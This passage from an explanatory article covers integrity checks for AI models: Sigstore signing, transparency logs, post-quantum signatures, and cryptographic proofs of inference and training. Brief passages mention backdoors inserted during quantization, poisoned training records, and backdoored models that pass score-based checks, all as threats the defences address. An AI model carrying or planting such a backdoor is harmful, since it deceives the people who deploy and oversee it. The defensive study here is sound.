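A maker who signs with a conventional key has to guard it for years. With Sigstore, the free signing service that OMS recommends, the maker logs in to sign and has no long-lived key to guard.

1. The signing tool generates a key pair for this release only.
2. The maker logs in through an ordinary account provider, which issues a signed token confirming the account's identity.
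3. Sigstore's certification authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate for the new public key in the name of that account. The certificate expires within minutes.
4. The tool signs the digest of the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. It then discards the private key.
5. Rekor returns evidence that it has recorded the signature, and the tool saves everything in one bundle for users to check.

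Rekor is a *transparency log*, a public, append-only record of signatures in which anyone can detect later changes. The idea comes from the web, where browsers and certification authorities adopted such logs after attackers broke into the authority DigiNotar in 2011. Each signature becomes a leaf of a growing Merkle tree. The log periodically signs a *checkpoint* containing the tree's current size and root. The maker's bundle includes the hashes that link its signature to one of these roots. In a log with a billion entries, this takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

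A dishonest log operator could still show the hospital a tree with a forged entry and show everyone else a tree without it. Engineers call this a split view. To prevent it, independent witnesses check that each new tree only adds to the previous one and then also sign the checkpoint, so a tree shown only to the hospital would lack their signatures.

The log makes signatures visible, but it cannot stop anyone from signing a bad model. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that this visibility protects users only if publishers watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

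### Datasets and training records

OMS treats a model as a directory of files, so Maruseac expects the same software to sign datasets with hardly any changes. Suppose the hospital's vendor divides a million patient records into 1,000 files, or shards. The vendor hashes each shard, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. The hospital can then check each shard when reading it during fine-tuning. If someone has changed one record since the vendor signed, the shard containing that record fails the check and the other 999 pass.

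After fine-tuning, the hospital can sign a record containing the digests of the base model, the dataset manifest, the training script and its settings, and the finished weights. If the vendor later admits that shard 412 was bad, the hospital can look up which of its models used that shard. Maruseac wants to feed such records into GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that could trace every affected model automatically. The signature shows that the hospital vouches for the record, but it doesn't prove that running this script on this data produced these weights.

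Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose letting a publisher prove that a dataset does or doesn't contain a certain item without revealing the whole dataset. A Merkle tree supports both proofs. The usual hashes linking a leaf to the root prove that an item is present. To prove that an item is absent, the publisher sorts the leaves by digest and shows the two neighbouring leaves it would have to fall between.

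However, plain hashes can leak private data, because someone who guesses a short patient record can hash the guess and check whether the digest appears in a proof. The paper's constructions also rely on the difficulty of discrete logarithms, the type of problem behind elliptic-curve keys, so they would need quantum-resistant replacements.

### Which links a quantum computer could forge

Every signature that Sigstore's public service relies on is classical, and an attacker could forge it using Shor's algorithm. The hashes and Merkle trees that connect these signatures are not at risk. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) presents three prototypes built at the software company Red Hat. One adds ML-DSA signatures to the log only. The other two also protect certificates, one by putting a second signature in each certificate and the other by signing certificates in batches.

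| Link | What a forger could do | Quantum-resistant in the Red Hat prototypes? |
|---|---|---|
| Account provider's login token | Obtain a certificate in the maker's name | Not covered |
| Fulcio's certificate | Make such a certificate without asking Fulcio | In two of the three |
| Maker's signature on the manifest | Sign a doctored model | No |
| Log's receipts and checkpoints | Show the hospital a false log | Yes |
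| Witness signatures | Endorse the false log | Not covered |

The log is the sensible place to start. In *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, a Sigstore developer who posts as Hayden-IO describes the attacks. A forger who has recovered a maker's key or Fulcio's key still needs a log entry, because the hospital's software rejects a bundle without one. The maker can find that entry. If the forger has also recovered the log's key, they can invent an entire log for the hospital that the maker never sees. Transparency.dev similarly warns that witnesses offer no protection against split views once someone can forge their signatures.

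The proposal is to sign each log checkpoint with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65. Software that doesn't support ML-DSA can still check the Ed25519 signature. If a quantum attack becomes known, users can pick a cut-off position in the log and accept only quantum-resistant signatures on models after it. They can still trust the older classical signatures if the checkpoint's ML-DSA signature is valid. One ML-DSA signature covers every earlier entry in the same log, so makers would not have to sign those models again.

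### Choosing new algorithms without new holes

Sigstore's developers originally hard-coded ECDSA on the curve P-256 with SHA-256 in most of the code. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* explains why they avoided making the algorithm configurable. Some software for JSON Web Tokens, a common format for login credentials, read the algorithm from the token itself, so it accepted forged tokens in which attackers had set the algorithm to "none".

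Trail of Bits, a security company, spent two years making Sigstore more flexible without repeating this mistake. Its engineers created a central list of permitted combinations of signature scheme and hash function. Operators in their configuration or users in their policy choose which combinations to accept, and nothing in the signed file can change that choice. In a demonstration, a private log configured to accept only two other combinations rejected a signature made with P-256. The company also implemented ML-DSA and LMS in Go, which Sigstore's services use, to show that the new design can support them.

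Sigstore (2025) chose ML-DSA over SLH-DSA as its first quantum-resistant option because ML-DSA signatures are smaller. A model publisher would hardly notice the difference, but Sigstore also serves makers of small software packages, and its log stores an entry for each signature. The project added ML-DSA to its specification so that signers could experiment with their own implementations. Operators of private instances can also use their own implementations once the services support it. The project is waiting for a well-reviewed version in Go's own cryptography library before offering ML-DSA on the public service. The lack of Go support also affected Conner, who had to write custom code to read certificates because Go's certificate software rejected ML-DSA keys.

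### How much larger the log would become

A log entry contains, among other things, the signer's public key, the signer's signature and the authority's signature on the certificate. With Ed25519, one public key and two signatures take 32 + 64 + 64 = 160 bytes. With ML-DSA-44, they take 1,312 + 2,420 + 2,420 = 6,152 bytes, about 38 times as much. For a billion entries, the keys and signatures take 6.2 TB instead of 160 GB.

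Real entries grow by a smaller factor because they also contain other data. Conner puts an entry at about 1.7 KB today and 19.3 KB with both kinds of signature in every certificate, using the larger ML-DSA-87. The bundle that a user downloads grows from 6.5 KB to 43.6 KB. For the hospital, this increase is negligible next to 140 GB. The larger entries burden the free public service, which has to store and send them, and databases and network software designed for small signatures. For this reason, Hayden-IO's proposal rules out quantum-resistant entries in the public log and adds the new signature only to checkpoints.

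Signing in batches avoids much of the growth. In Conner's third prototype, the authority collects certificate requests, arranges them in a Merkle tree and signs only the root, once with each kind of key. With 295 certificates in a batch, each takes up about 490 bytes in the log, less than a third of today's entry size. But signers have to wait for a batch to fill, and existing Sigstore software can't read the new certificates.

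*Simplicity through Transparency* presents a design that relies on the log even more. Blauzvern, who wrote it, is a Sigstore maintainer and a co-author of the paper by Meiklejohn and colleagues. The log would store less per signature, and users would need little more than a signed checkpoint to verify a file. An ML-DSA-65 signature and 30 linking hashes come to 4,269 bytes, so even with some witness signatures, the evidence could be about as small as today's bundle. But more would depend on the log's key, because witnesses can confirm that a log only grows, not that the person behind a new entry logged in.

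As of early October 2026, these remain designs and prototypes, and Sigstore does not appear to have announced quantum-resistant signing on its public service. The dual-signature proposal applies to version 2 of Rekor, which is already running. But Sigstore is keeping version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future", partly so that users might face one disruptive change instead of two. It has promised a separate post on its post-quantum plans.

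### Campbell's bill of materials

Software companies often publish a bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. Campbell (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Security*, proposes a version for models, with seven parts:

- the model's name, version, owner and intended use
- the datasets used for its original training
- the models it builds on
- the data, scripts and settings used for fine-tuning
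- the hardware and software of the training environment
- the files and containers used for deployment
- the hashes, signatures and certificates that protect the rest

Campbell recommends building in quantum-resistant signatures from the start because a model may stay in service long enough for someone to forge its classical ones. Campbell proposes signing models with both ML-DSA and a classical algorithm, and signing records for long-term storage with SLH-DSA.

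Campbell's worked example is a model of about 440 MB with 110 million parameters. An ML-DSA-65 signature, an ECDSA signature and the certificates total roughly 11.8 KB. Nobody has tested the scheme empirically. Campbell describes the example as an illustration and leaves validation to future work.

Two weaknesses are visible without a trial. First, Campbell allows older software to check only the classical signature during the transition, which leaves those users unprotected against a quantum attacker. Second, the list of datasets in the worked example comes from the maker's own documentation. A signature prevents others from changing that list later, but a maker can still leave out an embarrassing dataset and sign the incomplete list. The bill of materials is most useful when the maker is honest but a supplier is not, because it shows which models used the supplier's data.

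### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI, or since April according to Maruseac. On Kaggle, a platform for sharing models and datasets, the upload software creates an OMS signature and Kaggle's servers verify it, so publishers don't have to do anything extra.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. Few developers used optional signatures on the Python Package Index either, and many of those signatures were impossible to verify, so the index dropped the feature. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires signatures. Model hubs will probably have to require them as well, or create them automatically as Kaggle does.

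### What signing catches at the hospital

The table assumes that the maker and the data vendor sign their files and that the hospital checks the signatures.

| Attack | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The hub replaces the weights or the template | Yes, before loading |
| A thief uploads a doctored model with the maker's stolen hub token | Yes, because the token doesn't let the thief sign |
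| A stranger publishes a lookalike model | Only if the hospital specifies the signer it expects |
| The hub supplies an old release with a known flaw | No; the old signature is still valid, so the hospital has to know which release is current |
| An intruder edits the model on the hospital's server | Only at the next check |
| An insider edits the weights before the maker signs | No |
| A labeller poisons records before the vendor signs | No |
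| A thief signs with the maker's stolen key or login | No, but a log may reveal it later |
| An attacker with a quantum computer forges the maker's signature | Only if the hospital requires a quantum-resistant signature |
| A referral letter misleads the model | No |

A stolen signing key is the worst case for the hospital, because the doctored model passes every check. If the maker uses a conventional key and no log, it may never discover the theft. Sigstore doesn't use a long-lived key, so the thief has to take over the maker's account instead. Sigstore also records each new signature in a public log. A maker that watches the log can warn the hospital, though perhaps only after the hospital has loaded the model. The hospital can reduce this risk by waiting a few days before it installs a new release.

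Signing also does little for a hospital that runs a different file from the one the maker signed. If its server has too little memory for the 140 GB model, the hospital could download a copy that a third party has *quantized*, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, here about four instead of sixteen. Quantizing changes every digest, so the maker's signature no longer applies. The third party can sign the copy, but that signature proves only who made it, and it would be just as valid if they had inserted a backdoor during the conversion.

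In principle, anyone could repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with quantized models in GGUF, a popular format. Of the 198 that qualified, none recorded everything needed to rebuild the file exactly, though GGUF has no field for details such as the compiler settings. Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. Once they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on standard PC processors.

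One proposal is that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest of all the inputs, including the digest of the original weights and the software environment. Until converters do that, a hospital is better off checking the maker's signature on the full-size model and quantizing it itself.

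## The case for proving that training and inference were done correctly

A signature shows who vouched for a model, but not what a server later did with it. If the hospital's own server is too small for the full 140 GB model, the hospital can pay a hosting company to run it. The host downloads the files and checks the maker's signature, but the hospital sees only the answers. It can't tell whether they come from those files, a four-bit copy that is cheaper to run, or another model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives further examples, such as a fine-tuning service that skips part of a customer's data.

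A *proof of computation* is a short certificate that a stated program, run on committed inputs, gave the stated output. Here the program is the model's arithmetic, the inputs are its weights and the doctor's question, and the output is the answer. The host produces the proof and the hospital checks it with its own software, so it doesn't have to trust the host, its staff or its hardware. A proof could also show which version of a model is running, and *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that participants paid considerable attention to this use. An auditor could then confirm that the public gets the version that outside evaluators tested, and a developer could detect an insider who tampers with a deployed model.

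### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the work in a large language model consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose the host claims that C is the product of A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper check, which is to pick a random vector r and test whether

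C·r = A·(B·r).

This needs only three products of a matrix and a vector, or about 10⁸ operations, roughly 1,400 times fewer.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the host returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (3, 5), the hospital computes B·r = (45, 61) and then A·(B·r) = (167, 379). C·r is (167, 384), so the hospital rejects the answer. It would have missed the error only if the second number in r had been 0. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, with every entry of r drawn at random, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. For a prime near 2³¹, that is about one in two billion.

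If the host must hand over C before it learns r, a faster computer, quantum or otherwise, doesn't improve its odds. But the hospital needs A, B and C to run the check. To check a whole model, the hospital must hold all the weights, receive every intermediate result, and do all the computation except the matrix products.

### The sum-check protocol

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, here of 4,096 terms. The *sum-check protocol* lets the host prove a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, after which the hospital needs only one value related to those terms.

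Suppose the host claims that the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 10 add up to 20. Two bits are enough to label them, from 00 to 11, and one polynomial in which no variable is squared reproduces the whole list:

g(x₁, x₂) = 2 + 3x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂

For example, g(1, 0) = 5. All arithmetic wraps around at the prime 101.

1. The host adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 10x. The hospital checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 15, add up to 20. It then picks a random number, say 7, at which the formula gives 75.
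2. The host sends g(7, x) = 23 + 29x. The hospital checks that the values at 0 and 1, now 23 and 52, add up to 75. It picks another random number, say 4, and gets 139, which wraps to 38.
3. The hospital works out g(7, 4) from the polynomial. It also gets 38 and accepts the claim.

A host that claimed 21 would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 5 + 11x. Two different straight lines cross at most at one point, and these two differ at 7, where the false formula gives 82 instead of 75. The host then has to defend 82 with another false formula, and in the end its value disagrees with g(7, 4). The lie goes undetected only if one of the hospital's random numbers is a crossing point, which has a chance of at most 2 in 101 here. Real systems pick from far larger sets of numbers, which makes the chance much smaller.

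For the 4,096-square matrices, the hospital first picks a random point at which to evaluate the polynomial that represents C, which serves the same purpose as Freivalds' random vector. Twelve rounds of sum-check then reduce the claim about C to one value of the polynomial for A and one for B. A method called GKR, after its three inventors, chains these checks from the model's output back to its input, so each layer's leftover claim becomes the starting claim for the layer before it.

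Sum-check does not depend on any hardness assumption, so it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. *VeriLoRA* (2025) calls such methods "proofs" and calls methods that hold only against a computationally limited prover "arguments". By that definition, every practical system is an argument, because it adds a commitment that an unlimited prover could break.

### Turning a network layer into equations

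To use sum-check on a whole model, the host first writes the model as an *arithmetic circuit*. *zkComposer* (2026) describes this circuit as layers of gates that add or multiply whole numbers modulo a prime, with each network layer becoming one or more circuit layers.

Weighted sums fit this form directly, but comparisons don't. A common step called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and no short formula of additions and multiplications does that. So the host supplies the result y for an input z, and the circuit checks that y·(y − z) = 0 and that neither y nor y − z is negative. The first check allows only y = 0 or y = z. If z is 5, y can't be 0 because y − z would be negative, so y must be 5. If z is −3, y can't be −3 because that is negative, so y must be 0. To show that a number isn't negative, the host proves that it appears in a table of permitted values. More complicated functions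 use tables of matching inputs and outputs.

The arithmetic is done modulo a prime, so a badly designed circuit can accept a false result. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) uses a prime slightly below 2³¹, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of eight-bit numbers can already reach 2²⁹. If a larger sum exceeded the prime, a wrong value could satisfy the equation modulo the prime but not in ordinary arithmetic. Solberg therefore proves a bound for every step that rules this out.

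Ordinary AI servers use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can change with the software or the number of requests the server handles at once. The leading proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, and the host then has to serve the converted version.

### Committing to the weights, and how a quantum attacker could cheat

At the end of sum-check, the hospital needs one value of a polynomial that represents billions of weights, and it may not have those weights. A *polynomial commitment* solves this. Before answering any questions, the host publishes a short fingerprint of the polynomial. Later it can reveal the polynomial's value at any point the hospital chooses, with evidence that the value fits the fingerprint. The maker can sign the fingerprint, and this signature must also be quantum-resistant. Without the signature, the host could run the wrong model and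 prove that it ran that model correctly.

The best-known scheme, KZG, uses an elliptic curve. A group of people generate a secret number s, publish the points G, s·G, s²·G and so on, where G is a point on the curve, and then destroy s. Anyone can use these points to compute the commitment f(s)·G to a polynomial f without knowing s. The polynomial f(X) − v is divisible by X − z exactly when f(z) = v. To prove that f(z) = v, the host computes the quotient q(X) and publishes q(s)·G. The hospital then checks that q(s)·(s − z) = f(s) − v, using the published points instead of s itself.

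Say f(X) = 3X + 2 and s = 10, so the commitment is 32·G. The true value at 4 is 14. Dividing 3X − 12 by X − 4 gives 3, and the hospital confirms that 3 × (10 − 4) = 32 − 14. If the host claims the value is 20, the division leaves a remainder, so the host has no quotient to publish. But with Shor's algorithm, the host can recover s = 10 from the published points. It then calculates (32 − 20) / (10 − 4) = 2 and publishes 2·G, which passes the check.

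Everyone who uses the same published points depends on the same s, so an attacker who recovers it once can prove false claims about any of their models without stealing anyone's key.

Pedersen commitments, another curve-based type, fail in a similar way. A commitment to the number a has the form a·G + b·H, where b is random and nobody knows the number k for which H = k·G. If the host uses Shor's algorithm to find that H = 5·G, then it knows that a = 7 with b = 2 gives the same commitment, 17·G, as a = 12 with b = 1. It can then reveal either 7 or 12 as the committed number.

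Hash-based commitments have no such secret to recover. The host treats its data as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at, say, twice as many points as there are coefficients, and puts the values in a Merkle tree, whose root is the commitment. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than half of the points, so checking a few random points is very likely to expose a host that has switched to different data.

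The hospital also has to know that the values in the tree really come from a small polynomial. FRI, the most widely used test, repeatedly folds the polynomial in half. For f(X) = 3 + 5X + 2X² + 7X³, the even-numbered coefficients give 3 + 2Y and the odd-numbered ones 5 + 7Y, where Y stands for X². The hospital picks a random multiplier, say 10, and the host commits to the folded polynomial

(3 + 2Y) + 10·(5 + 7Y) = 53 + 72Y.

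The hospital can check the folding at X = 2 with two values from the first tree, f(2) = 77 and f(−2) = −55. Half their sum is 11, and their difference divided by 4 is 33. Since 11 + 10 × 33 = 341, the folded polynomial should equal 341 at Y = 4, and it does. Further folds reduce the polynomial to a single number. If the original values differ in many places from those of every low-degree polynomial, many spot checks fail. To prove that f(z) = v, the host applies the same test to the quotient from the KZG example.

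Ligero, another hash-based method, arranges the data in a grid and extends each row in the same way. The host then sends a random combination of the rows, which the hospital compares with a few randomly chosen columns.

The host can cheat in either method only by finding a hash collision or getting lucky in the spot checks. Estimates of the chance of getting lucky depend on results about these codes that mathematicians have only partly proved. The Ethereum Foundation's *better codes challenge* (2026) notes that nearly all hash-based proof systems in production rely on such results, and invites people to improve the proven bounds with AI agents. Solberg uses only bounds that are already proven, which requires more spot checks and makes the proofs larger.

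Lattice-based commitments are newer. The host commits to its data by writing it as small numbers and multiplying them by a public matrix. To substitute other data later, it would have to find different small numbers that give the same result. That problem is in the same family as the one behind ML-DSA and is equally exposed to any attack on structured lattices.

### Replacing the hospital's questions with hashes

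So far the hospital has had to send random numbers while the host builds the proof. With the *Fiat–Shamir* method, the host instead hashes everything it has written up to that point and uses the digest as the next random number. The host can't choose its messages to suit that number, because the number depends on the messages. The proof becomes a file that anyone can check later.

It can, however, keep trying slightly different messages until the hash produces a convenient number, so designers make success much rarer than they would in a live exchange. Solberg puts the chance of getting a false step through in Sable at 2⁻¹⁰³, including the effect of a small computing puzzle that slows each attempt. With Grover's algorithm, the search might take about 2⁵¹ sequential steps. At a generous one millisecond per step, a single quantum computer would need around 70,000 years. That margin is narrower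 than the one SHA-256 gives a signed file. Anyone who finds it too narrow can let the hospital choose the random numbers instead, which removes the opportunity to search.

### Proof systems for language models

In 2024, zkLLM proved the inference of a model with 13 billion parameters, which was very large for a proof at the time. The table compares it with three systems from 2026. Xia and colleagues report zkLLM's proving time, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured its checking time on a model with 7 billion parameters. The figures for FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic, come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The figures for Attestable, a company that hasn't published its code, come from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

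| System | Model | Proving speed on one GPU | Proof size | Checking time | What the commitment relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 s | Under 200 kB | 2.4 s (7-billion model) | Elliptic curve; Shor's algorithm breaks it |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s on one core | Hash function |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 s on 24 threads | Hash function |
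| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 to 77 tokens per second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | 0.2 to 0.6 s | Says it is post-quantum, without naming the method |

Quantum resistance has clearly not made these proofs slow, although the speeds are only roughly comparable because the systems ran on different GPUs and prove different things. Solberg calculates that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token (a word fragment that a language model reads or writes), although part of that comes from a newer GPU. The drawback is size. Sable's proof is about 700 times as large as zkLLM's, which matters little to a hospital with a fast connection but would be awkward on a phone. Attestable's proofs would be both fast and much smaller, if its claim holds. According to noze, the company has published too little about its method for outsiders to check.

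Some recent systems still use elliptic curves. *NanoZK* (2026) states that its commitment is not post-quantum secure, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which handles models of up to 70 billion parameters, uses a variant of KZG. A hospital that wants proofs to hold up against a quantum attacker has to check which commitment a system uses, because not all zero-knowledge proofs are post-quantum secure.

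Proving that a model ran correctly still takes far more computation than running it. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve uses about 72 times the GPU time of an ordinary server running the same model, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Solberg puts Sable's overhead at 41 to 50 times that of its own whole-number server, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. General-purpose proof systems have a much higher overhead of 100,000 to 1,000,000 times, according to *Jolt Atlas* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites an earlier system, VerInf, that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the model that FlashProve now handles at about 110 tokens per second.

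### What a valid proof covers

FlashProve's default setting proves a single token, the one the model ranks highest after a given text. An optional setting covers every token in a reply but accepts some that the model didn't rank highest. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use to vary their answers, and that a reply cut short still passes the check. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices, which follow from a number the host can't pick by itself.

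Both systems prove the whole-number version of the model. In Sable, this version and the ordinary 16-bit model have the same top choice for 86.3% of tokens in a standard text. Disagreements often involve near-synonyms, and Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two question-answering benchmarks. But small differences add up over a reply. If 5% of tokens differed at random, only about one 100-token reply in 170 would match completely. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic matched FlashProve's version at every position. An honest host that keeps its usual software therefore can't produce an exact proof. The hospital would have to test and approve the whole-number model as a separate product.

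Companies with secret models also need the proof to be *zero-knowledge*, meaning that it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge but Sable's are not, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 Sable proofs. The leak does no harm here because the hospital's model is open and the hospital already knows its own patients' notes.

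Software bugs are probably a more immediate danger than quantum computers. Trail of Bits exploited memory and logic errors in Google's code for a zero-knowledge proof about a quantum circuit to forge a proof of a better circuit than Google's. Anthropic and its partners used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove the security of FlashProve's protocol and to write a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier agreed with the slow one on every test proof, but no Lean proof covers the fast verifier itself.

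### Proofs of training

A proof of training would show that running the stated script on the committed data produced these weights, which a signed training record can't show. It would expose a contractor who trained on other data or edited the weights afterwards, but not a labeller who changed the records before the contractor committed to them, because the contractor would still be training on the committed data. The proof also has to fix the random numbers used in training, since someone who can pick them has some control over the result.

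Training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and carries its state from each step to the next (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a proof system for deep networks. The trainer updates the proof after each step, and each new proof also shows that the previous one is valid. The last proof therefore covers the whole run, and the trainer doesn't have to decide the number of steps in advance.

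So far, proofs of training for language models have covered only fine-tuning. VeriLoRA proves a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it adjusts only a small add-on to the model. According to Xia and colleagues, each step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps that normally takes a few minutes would therefore take 34 to 69 hours to prove. That might be acceptable for a medical model that changes twice a year, but with the same overhead, a one-month run to train a large model from scratch would take more than 80 years on the same machines. Xia and colleagues also group VeriLoRA with systems that usually rely on elliptic-curve commitments, so a user worried about quantum attackers would have to replace those commitments.

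Some researchers prove weaker claims so that the proofs are faster to produce. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is close to the best possible fit for its data, without following each training step. This suits simple models with a single best fit more than deep networks, which have many good fits. *zkLLMPoT*, by Xia and colleagues (2026), certifies that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor picks. They report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, however long the training took. But a backdoored model can reach the same score, so this kind of proof can't replace checking the training itself.

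*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training hide the data and the weights but not the training method, which anyone can read from the program that checks the proof. Many companies regard that method as a trade secret.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

*Proof-of-learning* (2021) is designed to avoid computationally heavy cryptography. The trainer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the order of the data and all settings. A verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and compares the results. The results never match exactly because floating-point arithmetic varies between machines, so the verifier has to accept small differences.

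Attackers can exploit the verifier's tolerance for small differences between its repeated training and the recorded copies of the weights. A forger who has only the finished weights can invent a series of earlier copies, then adjust the training examples slightly until each repeated interval ends close enough to the next copy. In published attacks, this took less work than real training. Other attacks exploit the verifier's choice of intervals. If the verifier repeats only the intervals in which the weights changed most, the forger can carry out a few large steps honestly and invent the rest.

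A quantum computer would make no difference to these attacks, because they don't involve breaking any cryptography. Training with exact whole-number arithmetic would remove the tolerance, though it would be somewhat slower and less accurate. The verifier could then reject any copy that differed by a single bit, but it would still need access to the data and would still check only part of the run.

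### Demanding proofs for a random sample

The hospital doesn't need a proof of every answer. The host can commit to its work on each question when it replies, and the hospital can then demand proofs for a few randomly chosen replies. If the host can't produce one, it fails the check, whatever excuse it gives. Checking only a sample addresses the strongest objection to proofs of inference, which is that nobody will pay fifty times the price for an answer.

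If the host cheats on a share f of its answers and the hospital checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Share of answers the host falsifies | 10 proofs | 100 proofs | 300 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% |

The number of proofs matters, rather than the share of answers they cover. A hospital that asks 10,000 questions a day and demands ten proofs a day will have 300 proofs after a month. If each proof costs fifty times as much as an answer, the proofs add 5% to the total bill. At Solberg's price, the 300 proofs would cost about $19, though proofs for a model with 70 billion parameters would cost more than proofs for his.

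Requiring proofs for a random sample of answers works well against a host that wants to save money, because swapping in a cheaper model pays off only if the host does it often. It does little against an intruder who wants to change one patient's dose. With 300,000 answers and 300 proofs a month, a single altered answer has a 0.1% chance of being in the sample. The hospital should therefore demand a proof for every answer that could do serious harm, such as any unusual dose, and sample the rest. The proof may arrive a minute or two after the answer, which is usually soon enough for a prescription.

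The same idea works within a single answer. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the host first commits to the intermediate results between all layers, then proves only a random selection of layers. If it cheated in one layer out of 80 and had to prove eight, the chance of catching it would be 10%. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the host puts every intermediate result in a Merkle tree and opens only those along random paths through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12, whereas zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove the same 7-billion-parameter model. The commitment relies only on hashes, so it also resists quantum attack. But the random paths will usually miss a change that affects few neurons.

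*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses sampling to check a model's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the host could keep its usual software. The host proves randomly chosen blocks of the computation, each within a rounding tolerance. By default, the scheme is designed to catch a host that gets at least half of the work wrong. Each of three groups of samples has at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of missing such a host, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts would be very unlikely to succeed. But a host that cheats on slightly less than half can pass every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and 6.6 times as much proving work. Song argues that typical ways of saving money, such as serving a smaller model, affect nearly all the work and so exceed the threshold.

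### Why homomorphic encryption doesn't prove anything

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with encrypted data. The hospital could encrypt a patient's notes, the host could run the model on them without being able to read them, and only the hospital could decrypt the answer. The usual schemes rely on lattice problems and should therefore resist quantum attack, but they don't protect the calculation against tampering.

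A toy version shows why. The hospital has a secret key of 7, and all numbers wrap around at 1,000. To encrypt a digit m, the hospital picks a random number a and a small error e, and sends a together with b = 7a + e + 100m. For the digit 4, with a = 31 and e = 3, b is 217 + 3 + 400 = 620. For the digit 2, with a = 50 and e = −2, b is 548. The host can add the two digits without knowing them by adding the two pairs, which gives a = 81 and b = 1,168, or 168 after wrapping. To decrypt, the hospital subtracts 7 × 81 = 567 from 168 and gets −399, which wraps to 601. It rounds this to 600 and divides by 100 to get 6.

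If the host adds 100 to b before sending it back, the hospital decrypts 701 and reads 7. The host has changed the dose without seeing it, and nothing looks wrong to the hospital. This is possible because the same property that lets the host calculate with encrypted data also lets it alter that data. The host could also have run a different model on the encrypted notes, and the answer would still have decrypted normally.

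The host could add a proof that it carried out the right operations on the encrypted numbers. That would give the hospital both privacy and integrity, but the host would have to run the much larger encrypted calculation and also prove it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes two protocols that build on private inference to give some assurance about the model with little added overhead. Privacy can help here because a host that can't read the questions can't tell which of them are tests. The hospital could mix in questions whose correct answers it already knows, and a host that had switched to a weaker model would risk getting some of them wrong.

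## The case for trusting attested hardware

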